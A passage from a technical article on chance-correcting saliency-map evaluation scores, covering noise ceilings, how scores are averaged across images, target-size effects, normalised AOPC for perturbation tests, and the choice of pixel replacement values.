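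UNISAL still exceeds 100 per cent, so even 256 viewers don't provide a true ceiling on this metric. The analysis by Kümmerer and colleagues suggests this is partly because a map built from people's gaze includes their habit of looking at the middle of the image, which shuffled AUROC penalises. When Sirotkina divided each network's map by that network's average map, the four networks scored 0.552 to 0.560 on the full set of news images, above the 0.547 scored by the map from other viewers. The human map would need the same treatment to serve as a ceiling for those scores.

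### When the ceiling is wrong

A ceiling set too low inflates every corrected score by the same factor, (true ceiling − chance)/(estimated ceiling − chance). If Bylinskii and colleagues had used the single viewer's 0.80 as the ceiling instead of 0.92, the factor would be 0.42/0.30 = 1.4, and the centre map's corrected score would rise from 0.67 to 0.93. The models' ranking on that dataset would not change, but each model would appear closer to human performance than it is.

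Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts noisy brain recordings. In November 2026, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for the common ways of estimating the highest possible correlation, and checked them on simulated and real recordings. For split halves whose averages correlate at r, the estimate is

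ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

The fraction corrects for each half having only half the data. The square root is needed because each half contains measurement noise and a model's prediction does not. With r = 0.60, the fraction is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. A model with a correlation of 0.60 would score 1.00 when divided by the raw split-half correlation, 0.80 when divided by the fraction, and 0.69 when divided by the ceiling. Maier and colleagues note that researchers often omit the square root. The formula applies to correlations and has no direct equivalent for AUROC.

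Their equations also apply to the main ceiling used by Christian and colleagues, the average correlation between two viewers. If viewers share one pattern and differ only by independent noise, this correlation is the square of the best correlation a map can have with one viewer. The best possible score on the social task would then be about √0.272 = 0.52. The CNN with an LSTM scored 0.24, which would be less than half of this ceiling instead of 89 per cent of the original one. The decoders' relative scores would not change, because every network's score is divided by the same ceiling.

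When people differ in their actual responses, and not just in noise, several estimators of the ceiling are too low. The split-half error shrinks as the number of people grows, but the leave-one-out estimate stays below the true ceiling even with unlimited people. This matters for models that make a separate prediction for each person, since other people's data can't reveal what is particular to that person. Most gaze maps make a single prediction for everyone, which avoids this bias. Tailored maps might not gain much anyway. Sirotkina found that a map built from one demographic group's gaze predicted that group only marginally better than a map built from everyone's.

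When the evaluator knows only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the score without normalisation to the score divided by the bound, capped at 1. The equivalent for AUROC would use an ideal of 1 to calculate the lower end. TranSalNet-Dense, another network in Sirotkina's panel test, had a shuffled AUROC of 0.541, which gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.82.

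Reporting a score as a percentage of the ceiling can mislead even when the ceiling is correct. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained a language model to arrange 627 sentences internally in a way that resembled the arrangement of people's brain responses to them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.34, compared with 0.10 after training on the same sentences without the brain responses. Two halves of the participants, compared with each other, scored 0.54, so the model seemed to reach 62 per cent of the ceiling. But the same training with the brain responses shuffled across sentences scored 0.31. With that score as 0 and the ceiling as 1, the model's corrected score is about 0.12.

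The ceiling also has a baseline. Rahbar found that a shuffled set of brain responses scores 0.20 against the real set, so some of the 0.54 between the two halves would appear without any shared response to the sentences. Rahbar warns against subtracting this 0.20 from the model's score, because the model trained without the brain responses scored only 0.10. A score's baseline has to come from the same kind of comparison as the score itself.

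People's habit of looking at the middle of an image has a similar effect in gaze data. Two groups of viewers agree partly because both look there, and subtracting 0.5 from an AUROC leaves that agreement in both the model's score and the human ceiling. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a map based only on this habit, and not on the image, reaches 67 per cent of the ceiling.

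## Averaging corrected scores over images

To score a method on a dataset, an evaluator can correct each image's score and then average the results, or average the raw scores and then correct the average. The order can change which method scores higher. Suppose an evaluator uses the energy score to compare methods A and B on two photographs. The target covers a tenth of the frame in one photograph and eight tenths in the other.

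| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, ρ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Raw score, ρ = 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Average of the raw scores | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Corrected score, ρ = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Corrected score, ρ = 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of the corrected scores | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Correction of the averages | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Method A has the higher raw average. It also scores higher in the last row, which shows the raw averages corrected for the average chance score of 0.45. For A, this gives (0.66 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) = 0.38. But if the evaluator corrects each image's score before averaging, B scores almost twice as high as A.

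### Why the order matters

Let d be an image's ideal score minus its chance score, and c its corrected score. By the correction formula, raw − chance = d × c. Adding this up over all images and dividing by the sum of the d values gives

correction of the averages = (d₁c₁ + d₂c₂ + …) / (d₁ + d₂ + …)

So correcting the averages gives an average, weighted by d, of the corrected scores. In the example, d is 0.9 for the small target and 0.2 for the large one, so the small target counts 4.5 times as much. A is better on the small target.

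Correcting the averages also can't change the ranking of methods on a single dataset, so a method that leads because of the mix of target sizes will still lead.

The weights depend on the metric. With AUROC, d is 0.5 for every image, so correcting before averaging gives the same result as correcting after. With intersection over union for the top quarter of the pixels, d is 0.86 when the target also covers a quarter of the image and 0.08 when it covers four fifths. Correcting after averaging then mostly measures performance on images where the target is close in size to the chosen pixel budget.

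Citation analysts argued over the same choice in 2010. Leiden University's centre for science studies rated research groups by dividing their total citations by the total expected for papers in the same fields. *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) showed that this ratio is an average of the ratios for single papers, weighted by their expected citations. In the paper's example, one group has 1.00 and 2.00 times the expected citations in two subfields, and another has 2.20 and 1.20 times. The second group has the higher average (1.70 to 1.50), but the first has the higher ratio of totals (1.67 to 1.53). Dividing actual and expected citations in the second subfield by four changes the ratios of totals to 1.33 for the first group and 1.87 for the second, which reverses their order, although neither group's performance relative to its subfields has changed.

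A change in framing alone can cause the same reversal. Suppose the second photographer had stood further back, so that the target covered a tenth of the frame, and both maps had kept their corrected scores. The two images would then have equal weights, and correcting the averages would give A 0.27 and B 0.51, reversing the ranking.

### What each average measures

The average of the corrected scores estimates what fraction of the way from chance to ideal a method gets on an average image. Correcting the average scores instead gives the method's total improvement over chance across the dataset, as a fraction of the total improvement available.

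Moed (2010), in *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre*, defended the ratio of totals for research groups. Moed argued that other researchers tend to cite a few flagship papers to acknowledge a whole programme, so 100 citations should count the same whether they go to two papers or ten. Waltman and colleagues preferred the average of ratios but accepted the ratio of totals for some quantities. Income per head in the European Union, for example, is total income divided by total population, not the average of the national figures.

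Moed's defence depends on the papers forming one body of work. Test photographs rarely form a single body of work, and a user usually looks at one map at a time, so averaging the corrected scores is the better default. Correcting the averages is still defensible when a paper reports only averages, or when the correction is undefined for single images, as it is for a centre map in the pointing game.

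Some evaluators use a third procedure, which is harder to defend. They pool the pixels of all images and compute a single AUROC or precision–recall curve. Suppose two images of equal size have ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, and both maps are random noise, but every value in the second map is higher than every value in the first. Each map alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but the pooled AUROC is 0.85 because most target pixels are in the second image and most background pixels are in the first.

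This has also happened in weather forecasting. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) simulated two islands with different climates, where each forecast was a random draw from the island's own climate and so had no skill. Scores computed from the pooled data were positive, and they rose as the climates grew further apart. The effect was also large in real rainfall forecasts for the United States over 25 winters. The equitable threat score, a chance-corrected relative of intersection over union, was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

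Correcting the averages avoids this false skill, because a weighted average of zeros is zero, but the weights are still unequal. In another simulation by Hamill and Juras, one island had a score of about 0 and the other 0.53. The pooled score was 0.50, because the second island supplied more than 98 per cent of the correctly forecast events.

### When the target nearly fills the frame

Averaging the corrected scores also has a weakness. When the chance score is close to the ideal score, the formula divides by a small number, so a tiny change in the raw score causes a large change in the corrected one.

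| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a 0.02 change in the raw energy score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Lowest corrected energy or pointing score | −0.11 | −1 | −4 | −19 |
| Lowest corrected rank accuracy | −0.11 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Lowest corrected AUROC | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At ρ = 0.95, a map with a raw energy score of 0.85 has a corrected score of −2. If 19 other images each have a corrected score of 0.40, that image lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.28. The most extreme negative scores arise only with the energy score and the pointing game, so switching to rank accuracy or AUROC removes them. Rank accuracy, for example, can't fall far below chance on a huge target, because most of the highest-ranked pixels must lie inside it.

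An evaluator who wants to keep the energy score could weight each image by d, which removes the instability but is equivalent to correcting the averages. Weighting by d² would give the least noisy average if raw scores were equally noisy on all images and the method worked equally well at every target size. The second condition fails in the two-photograph example, where d² weights would give A 0.43 and B 0.25, an even larger lead for A than before.

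A median limits the influence of images with extreme scores. *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time* (2011) objected that both sides of the Leiden dispute relied on arithmetic averages of highly skewed data, and saliency scores can be skewed too. But a random map's median corrected score need not be zero. In the pointing game with ρ = 0.2 on every image, a random map misses four times out of five and scores −0.25 for each miss, so its median is −0.25 although its expected average is 0. The evaluator therefore has to find a separate chance level for the median, which can be done by simulation.

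Excluding the most extreme images is simple and works well if the evaluator sets the rule before seeing any scores. The rule can be much looser than the usual limits on target size. Requiring d to be at least 0.1 removes only targets that cover more than nine tenths of the image, whereas Schulz and colleagues' 33 per cent limit removed most of ImageNet's validation images. If the evaluator chooses the limit after seeing the scores, that choice can determine the winner. In the two-photograph example, dropping the larger target leaves A ahead by 0.44 to 0.22.

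Clipping negative scores at zero biases the average upward. A random map's corrected scores average zero because the negative scores balance the positive ones, and clipping removes only the negative ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, clipping raises their average to 0.20. In the pointing game, a hit has a corrected score of 1 and a miss has a negative score, so clipping sets every miss back to 0 and restores the raw score exactly.

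### Reporting by target size

Separate averages for small, medium and large targets show whether one method is better than another on some sizes and worse on others, which a single average hides. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. The score was the area under the curve of intersection over union across 19 thresholds. The ranking of the methods depended on target size.

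| Raw score | Small lesions | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |

Blur IG ranks second of the seven methods on small lesions and sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM moves from sixth to third. Aksoy calls the 269 per cent rise in Grad-CAM's score the most dramatic sensitivity to size in the study. But the score expected by chance also rises with lesion size. Uniform noise would score about 0.04 on a lesion covering a twentieth of the image and 0.14 on one covering a fifth, a rise of 237 per cent. Much of the methods' improvement on larger lesions could therefore come from chance. Blur IG's score stays constant, which may mean that its maps get worse as lesions get larger.

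A map's chance score depends on how its values are distributed, because the thresholds apply to those values. A map with a few very high values keeps few pixels at most thresholds, so its chance score differs from that of a diffuse map, and uniform noise is only an approximate reference. Shuffling the pixels of each real map would give a reference with the same values in random places. This correction could change the ranking within each size band, since each method would have its own chance score.

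### Comparing datasets and groups

Correcting for chance makes scores on different datasets easier to compare, but averages can still differ because the datasets contain different mixes of targets. Suppose a method has a corrected energy score of 0.5 on every small target (ρ = 0.1) and 0.2 on every large one (ρ = 0.6). If 80 per cent of targets are small in the first dataset and 20 per cent in the second, the method's average score is 0.44 on the first and 0.26 on the second.

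| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average corrected score | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Average corrected score, sizes weighted equally | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The raw average is better on the second dataset and the corrected average is better on the first, although the method works equally well on both at each target size. Giving the size bands the same weights in both datasets removes the differences.

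*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* reports that random maps overlapped the left ventricle by 0.164 on average in adults and 0.124 in children, because a child's ventricle covers less of the grid. Comparing raw overlaps would therefore favour the adults' maps. Dividing by the chance overlap favours small targets, as it does with the size-weighted energy score. A map with an overlap of 1 would have a ratio of about 6.1 in adults and 8.1 in children, so the observed ratios of 4.20 and 4.71 don't show that the maps were better for children.

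The order of averaging may matter in that study too. The average overlap in adults across three training runs of one model was 0.497, which is 3.0 times 0.164, but the published ratio is 3.55. Calculating the ratio for each patient before averaging could produce a higher figure, since small ventricles can have very high ratios.

Target size is only one of the ways in which groups differ. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breast tissue, which can hide them on a mammogram. The study scored 1,345 images with a measure called the energy lift:

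energy lift = log₂(saliency per pixel in the lesion / saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast)

A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. Jaheen mixed 1 per cent of a uniform map into each saliency map to keep the score finite. With that mixture, the highest possible lift is 12.9 bits for a lesion covering 1.3 per cent of the breast and 10.0 bits for one covering 10 per cent. The chance score is therefore the same for every lesion, but the ideal score varies with lesion area, which Jaheen adjusted for separately.

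Grad-CAM's lift was 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts than in other breasts, and its highest point hit 44 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts, compared with 58 per cent in the others. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance can't explain this. But 59 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts were calcifications, compared with 32 per cent in the others, and calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. After adjustment for lesion type, size and other features of the images, the difference in lift between dense and other breasts shrank to −0.15 bits, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.53 to 0.23.

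If dense tissue affects which kinds of lesions radiologists find, adjusting for lesion type removes part of the density effect that the gap is meant to measure. Adjusting only for factors that density doesn't affect left a gap of 0.51 bits. The unadjusted gap still describes the maps that patients with dense breasts would actually receive.

Averaging over a changing mix of cases can also hide a difference. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly a classifier's Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image. For one network, the median with all findings pooled was only 0.010 lower at Stanford than at the training hospital. When findings were considered separately, the maps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of six,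 with a drop of 0.230 for an enlarged heart. The pooled median barely changed because the network flagged a different mix of findings at Stanford.

### Several objects in one image

When an image contains several targets, most evaluators merge them into one region, and the largest object then dominates the score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Size-Invariance Matters*, examined this problem in salient object detection, where a model outlines the objects that stand out in a picture. Their first example was the mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel between the model's output and the true mask. If an image of S pixels is divided into parts of S₁, S₂ and so on, the error splits up as

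error = (S₁/S) × error in part 1 + (S₂/S) × error in part 2 + …

When an image contains a large object and a small one, a model that outlines the large object perfectly and misses the small one can have the same error as a model that finds part of both. Li and colleagues therefore compute the error in a box around each object and give every box the same weight. They add the background error with a weight α, equal to the background's area divided by the total area of the boxes. With a single object, these weights give the ordinary error.

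An extension, *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (Bao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), shows that AUROC splits up in the same way. AUROC has a chance score of 0.5 for any target, but for an image with several objects it is an average of the objects' separate AUROCs, weighted by size. Each separate AUROC compares one object's pixels with all the background pixels. Suppose one dog covers 0.30 of an image and another covers 0.03. A map that ranks the large dog above all the background and the small dog below it has an AUROC of 0.91, although it misses the small dog completely. With equal weights it scores 0.50, the chance score. A map with an AUROC of 0.80 on each dog scores 0.80 under either weighting, which is lower than the first map's ordinary AUROC but higher than its equal-weight score.

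Scoring each dog separately requires a change to the energy score, because a map can't put all its attribution on both dogs at once. The evaluator can restore an ideal score of 1 by leaving out the other dog's pixels when scoring each one. Suppose a map puts 0.60 of its attribution on the large dog, 0.01 on the small one and 0.39 on the background. The merged region gets a corrected score of (0.61 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.42. For the large dog alone, the raw score is 0.60/0.99 = 0.61 and the chance score is 0.30/0.97 = 0.31, so the corrected score is 0.43. For the small dog, the corrected score is −0.02. The average of the two is 0.21, half the score for the merged region.

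Many datasets don't mark objects separately, so Bao and colleagues treat each connected region of the mask as one object. Two people squatting side by side then count as one object, and a lamp post in front of a dog can split the dog's mask into two objects, each with full weight.

Li and colleagues argue that favouring large objects is unjustified without further information about what the objects mean. This argument is persuasive for a detector, which should find every object. But a classifier may need only one of two dogs to output "dog". A faithful saliency map would then leave out the other dog, and equal weights would penalise the map. Equal weights suit models whose output depends on every object, such as one that counts them. For a classifier, the merged region is the safer target, although the evaluator could also report the score for each object.

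### Equal steps and equal gains

The corrected energy score and the energy lift in bits are both zero for a random map, but equal gains in the score can correspond to different gains in lift. A method with a score of 0.6 is therefore not necessarily twice as good as one with 0.3. For a target with ρ = 0.1, raising the score from 0 to 0.2 makes the target's saliency per pixel 3.5 times that of the background, a gain of 1.8 bits. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the ratio from 7.7 to 16, a gain of 1.1 bits. For a target with ρ = 0.6, raising the score from 0 to 0.2 adds only 0.5 bits.

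*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* questions whether a share of the possible gain is a useful measure, and proposes reporting the plain difference between the two scores instead. For saliency maps this would be raw − chance, which avoids dividing by a small number. But the difference can't exceed 0.2 when the target covers 0.8 of the image, so averaging the differences again favours small targets. In the two-photograph example, the difference is 0.21 for A and 0.18 for B.

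A localisation score also does not measure how much the model relies on the target. In the echocardiography study, two models' overlaps were 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, a difference of 18 per cent. But replacing the ventricle changed the first model's prediction twice as much as replacing a control region of the same size, and for the second model it was six times as much. Corrected scores are good evidence that one method's maps agree better with the targets than another's on the same images, but a claim about how much better one method is needs a second measure tied to the maps' purpose.

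### What to report

The distribution of ρ is the first thing to report, because it determines how much the order of averaging matters. A histogram is best, but the median, the quartiles and the share of images with ρ above 0.8 take only one line. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for testing colonoscopy classifiers, includes each lesion's area fraction as an outcome and also scores random maps and a centred blob. It also counts ties, which occurred at the cut-off for the top 20 per cent of pixels in 1,233 of 6,000 maps.

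The average chance and ideal scores belong in the same table as the raw and corrected scores, with a note on the order of averaging, so that readers can check the correction or switch to a different reference. A reference estimated from a small sample can bias the corrected score, because the correction divides by a noisy estimate. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* gives an example with two equally accurate forecasters, where the corrected score should be 0. When each forecaster's squared error comes from only ten forecasts, the expected corrected score is 1 − 10/8 = −0.25. Calculating chance directly from ρ avoids this bias.

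Confidence intervals can come from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data:

1. Draw images at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original dataset.
2. Compute the average corrected score of every method on that sample.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

Images that share a patient or a scene aren't independent, so they have to be resampled together. Jaheen resampled the 751 patients rather than the 1,345 images. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested maps on 368 edited photographs from 217 scenes and resampled whole scenes where they could. The quality of their target masks varied with the editing tool. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the mask was 34.5 per cent for one tool and 0.19 per cent for another,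 so they name the tool behind each localisation result.

Comparisons between methods should use the difference on each image:

corrected A − corrected B = (raw A − raw B) / (ideal − chance)

When two methods' corrected scores on the same image are subtracted, the chance score cancels in the numerator, so an error in it affects the difference only through the denominator. Pairing the scores by image also removes the variation from some images being easier for every method. Suppose the corrected scores of two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.3 over 300 images and a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.011, compared with 0.024 if the evaluator treats the two sets of scores as independent.

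Kuturin and colleagues apply the same idea to reference maps. They accept a map as an explanation only if the interval for its paired advantage over the best trivial map, such as noise or a centred blob, lies entirely above zero. They add that an interval containing zero doesn't prove the map has no advantage, since the sample may be too small to show one.

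## Correcting scores based on removing parts of the input

Perturbation scores track a model's output as the evaluator removes highly ranked parts of the input. They have no target region, so we can't get a chance score from the area fraction. Their chance and ideal scores depend on the model, because models differ in how many parts of the input they use and how they combine them.

### The area over the perturbation curve

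Suppose the input is a film review with N words. The evaluator removes the words one at a time, usually by replacing each with a neutral placeholder, and records the model's output after every removal. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in output:

AOPC = average, over i = 1 to N, of (output on the full input − output after the first i removals)

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-ranked words are removed first. It should be high, because removing the important words should lower the output quickly. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-ranked words are removed first, and it should be low.

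Even a perfect map can get a mediocre score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Normalized AOPC* using invented models with four inputs. Every input is 1, the output is 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The first model adds up the inputs with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct attributions are the weights.

If the inputs with the largest weights are removed first, the first model's output has dropped by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each removal, so its comprehensiveness is 0.75. The second model's output has dropped by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives 0.90. Both maps are exactly right, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one input. That may be desirable in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure it separately. They found eleven studies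 at leading machine learning venues that compared AOPC scores between models.

### Rescaling between the worst and best orders

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order could achieve for a given model and input, and to rescale between them:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

Both scores use the same two limits. The highest AOPC is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency. After rescaling, both correct maps above have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

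The exact version of the method tries all N! orders of removing the words, which is 479 million for a 12-word text. But the model's output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order of their removal, so the evaluator can find the same best and worst orders by running the model once for each of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of missing words and storing the outputs. The number of sets still doubles with every extra word, so longer texts need an approximation.

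Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up a shortlist of promising orders:

1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order on the shortlist by every word it has not yet removed, and add the resulting drop in output to that order's running total.
3. Keep the B orders with the highest totals.
4. Repeat until no words are left. The best total divided by N is the estimated upper limit.
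5. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to estimate the lower limit.

The shortlist's length B starts at 1 and doubles until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. Beam search can miss the true extremes, so the range it finds may be too narrow but never too wide. If a saliency method finds a better order than the search did, its normalised score will be above 1.

### Where a random order falls

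Normalised AOPC fixes the two ends of the scale but not the score for a random order. Two further models from Edin and colleagues show this problem because their inputs interact. The OR model outputs 0.7 if at least one of inputs 1 and 2 is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of inputs 3 and 4 is present. The AND model has the same weights but adds each one only if both inputs in the pair are present. The limits in the table are the published ones, and the random scores are calculated here by averaging over all 24 orders.

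| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order | Highest AOPC | Normalised score of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Weights 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 2/3 |

In the OR model, a pair keeps contributing until both of its inputs are removed. The probabilities that a random order has removed both after one, two, three and four removals are 0, 1/6, 1/2 and 1, which average 0.417. In the AND model, a pair stops contributing once either input is removed. The probabilities of this are 1/2, 5/6, 1 and 1, which average 0.833.

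If a model only adds up its inputs, a random order's AOPC is, on average, exactly halfway between those of the best and worst orders. This is because the worst order is the best order reversed, and the AOPCs of any order and its reverse average to (N + 1)/(2N) times the total drop. Redundant inputs move the random score below the midpoint because early removals have little effect, while inputs that only work together move it above.

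A normalised score can therefore mislead about which map is better than chance. In the AND model, removing the inputs in the order 3, 1, 2, 4 gives an AOPC of 0.825 and a normalised score of 0.64, but a random order does slightly better on average. In the OR model, the order 1, 3, 2, 4 beats a random order, even though it gives an AOPC of 0.425 and a normalised score of 0.36.

The general correction puts chance at a common point by rescaling between random and best:

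corrected comprehensiveness = (comprehensiveness − random AOPC) / (highest AOPC − random AOPC)

corrected sufficiency = (random AOPC − sufficiency) / (random AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The AND order now scores −0.09 and the OR order 0.05. The corrected score is (normalised score − p)/(1 − p), where p is the normalised score of a random order, so an evaluator who already has normalised comprehensiveness scores only needs to know p.

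### Twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested the rescaling on twelve publicly available language models spanning four architectures. Each model had been trained on one of five datasets, covering sentiment in reviews, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. They used eight saliency methods to explain the models' predictions. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible score on the first model and poor on the second.

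The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling. A correlation of 1 means the order didn't change, and 0 means as many pairs swapped places as kept them.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
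| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the order of the saliency methods within a model. The lowest correlation, 0.25, comes from a dataset with only three models, where swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers its correlation from 1 to 0.33.

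Every method gets the same random and ideal references on a given input, so the small changes within a model come only from averaging the rescaled scores.

The effect was larger on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that models use only a few words of a long text, so removing most words changes nothing, and the lowest and highest possible scores move towards 0 and 1. For example, if a model adds up equal contributions from four words, its AOPC can range from 0.50 to 0.70 in a five-word text and from 0.05 to 0.97 in a 50-word text. The raw score on the longer text is therefore already close to a normalised one.

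Large differences between models remained after rescaling. On longer Yelp reviews, the best saliency method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's inputs interact in ways that saliency methods assume they don't. But without the score of a random order, it is hard to tell how bad 0.44 is. If a random order would score 0.5 on RoBERTa, the corrected score is −0.12, and the best available method is worse than removing words at random. If RoBERTa is as redundant as the OR model, the corrected score is 0.16.

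Adding the random order takes little computation compared with finding the limits. A plain AOPC needs N runs of the model, and beam search needs about B × N². With B = 5, which was enough for four of the datasets, beam search on a 100-word text takes 50,000 runs, or around a minute for BERT on an A100 graphics processor. Texts of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, took about ten minutes each. Twenty random orders would add 2,000 runs for the 100-word text.

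The search needed a much longer shortlist for AG-News (B = 1,000), although the texts are short. At the median length of 37 words, that takes about 1.4 million runs per text. Edin and colleagues speculate that some groups of words in these texts affect the prediction only when they are removed together, so a shorter shortlist drops the right order before the search has removed the whole group. The limits don't depend on the saliency method, so an evaluator can compute them once and reuse them for every method.

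Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling when comparing scores between models, even two training runs of the same architecture, and when judging whether a single score is high. They consider it unnecessary for ranking saliency methods on one model and one dataset, though they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. The same applies to correcting for chance. Raw scores are enough to show which of two methods did better on one model, but not whether either method beat a random order.

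### The replacement value

A model usually can't accept an image with missing pixels, so the evaluator has to replace them with something, and the choice of replacement can reverse a result. For example, a model might output the weighted sum of the brightness of two pixels, where pixel A has weight 1 and brightness 0.9, and pixel B has weight 2 and brightness 0.6. Replacing them with black (0) lowers the output by 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, so the best order removes B first. Replacing them with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so the best order removes A first. A map that ranks B first therefore has a corrected score of 1 with black and −1 with grey, and correcting for chance can't determine which replacement is right.

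Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a more general version for linear models. If the evaluator replaces pixels with zero, methods that take the pixel's value into account, such as integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion, score best on deletion. If the evaluator instead adds uniform random noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best. The noise has the same distribution whatever the pixel's original value, so only the weight matters.

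They also tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion score tracks the model's output as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and the ranking of methods by this score changed greatly depending on the replacement. The insertion score tracks the output as those pixels are added back to a blank image, and it gave a much more stable ranking.

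That stability is only partly reassuring because, on average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image, so Picard and colleagues conclude that it mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again.

An ideal replacement would remove all information and still leave an ordinary-looking image. None of the existing replacements did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence stays in the picture. Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement image for each network, optimised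 so that the features entering the network's last layer are all zero. This gave a better trade-off than the other replacements, although the optimisation isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of a field in a satellite image, and the classifier's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Removing such pixels first makes the initial drop in confidence negative, so the lowest possible AOPC can be below zero. Black is a poor replacement in near-infrared images because some radiation is always present, so a value of zero doesn't represent an absence of evidence.

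Images of fields and forests also behave like the OR model, because every patch contains much the same evidence. In another image, removing the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels left a confidence of 0.98, and removing the highest-ranked half left 0.64. A faithful map will get a low comprehensiveness score on such an image, but so will a random one, and the correction accounts for this.

Parts removed in random order have to be replaced in the same way as parts removed using the real maps. The grain of the random order also matters, because scattered holes can disrupt a network more than a compact patch of the same area. This may be why a random map sometimes does well on deletion. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared nine saliency methods with random noise, an edge detector and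 a centred blob. With a ResNet-50, the noise ranked highly on two deletion scores, and none of the perturbation scores they tried put all three uninformative maps near the bottom on every network and dataset. For one of the deletion scores, the rank correlation between results with different replacement values was sometimes below 0.2.

Noise blurred to match the coarseness of the real maps is a useful second reference. Repeating the evaluation with several replacement values, as Stassin and colleagues recommend, shows whether a method still outperforms both kinds of noise when the value changes.

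### Subtracting deletion from insertion

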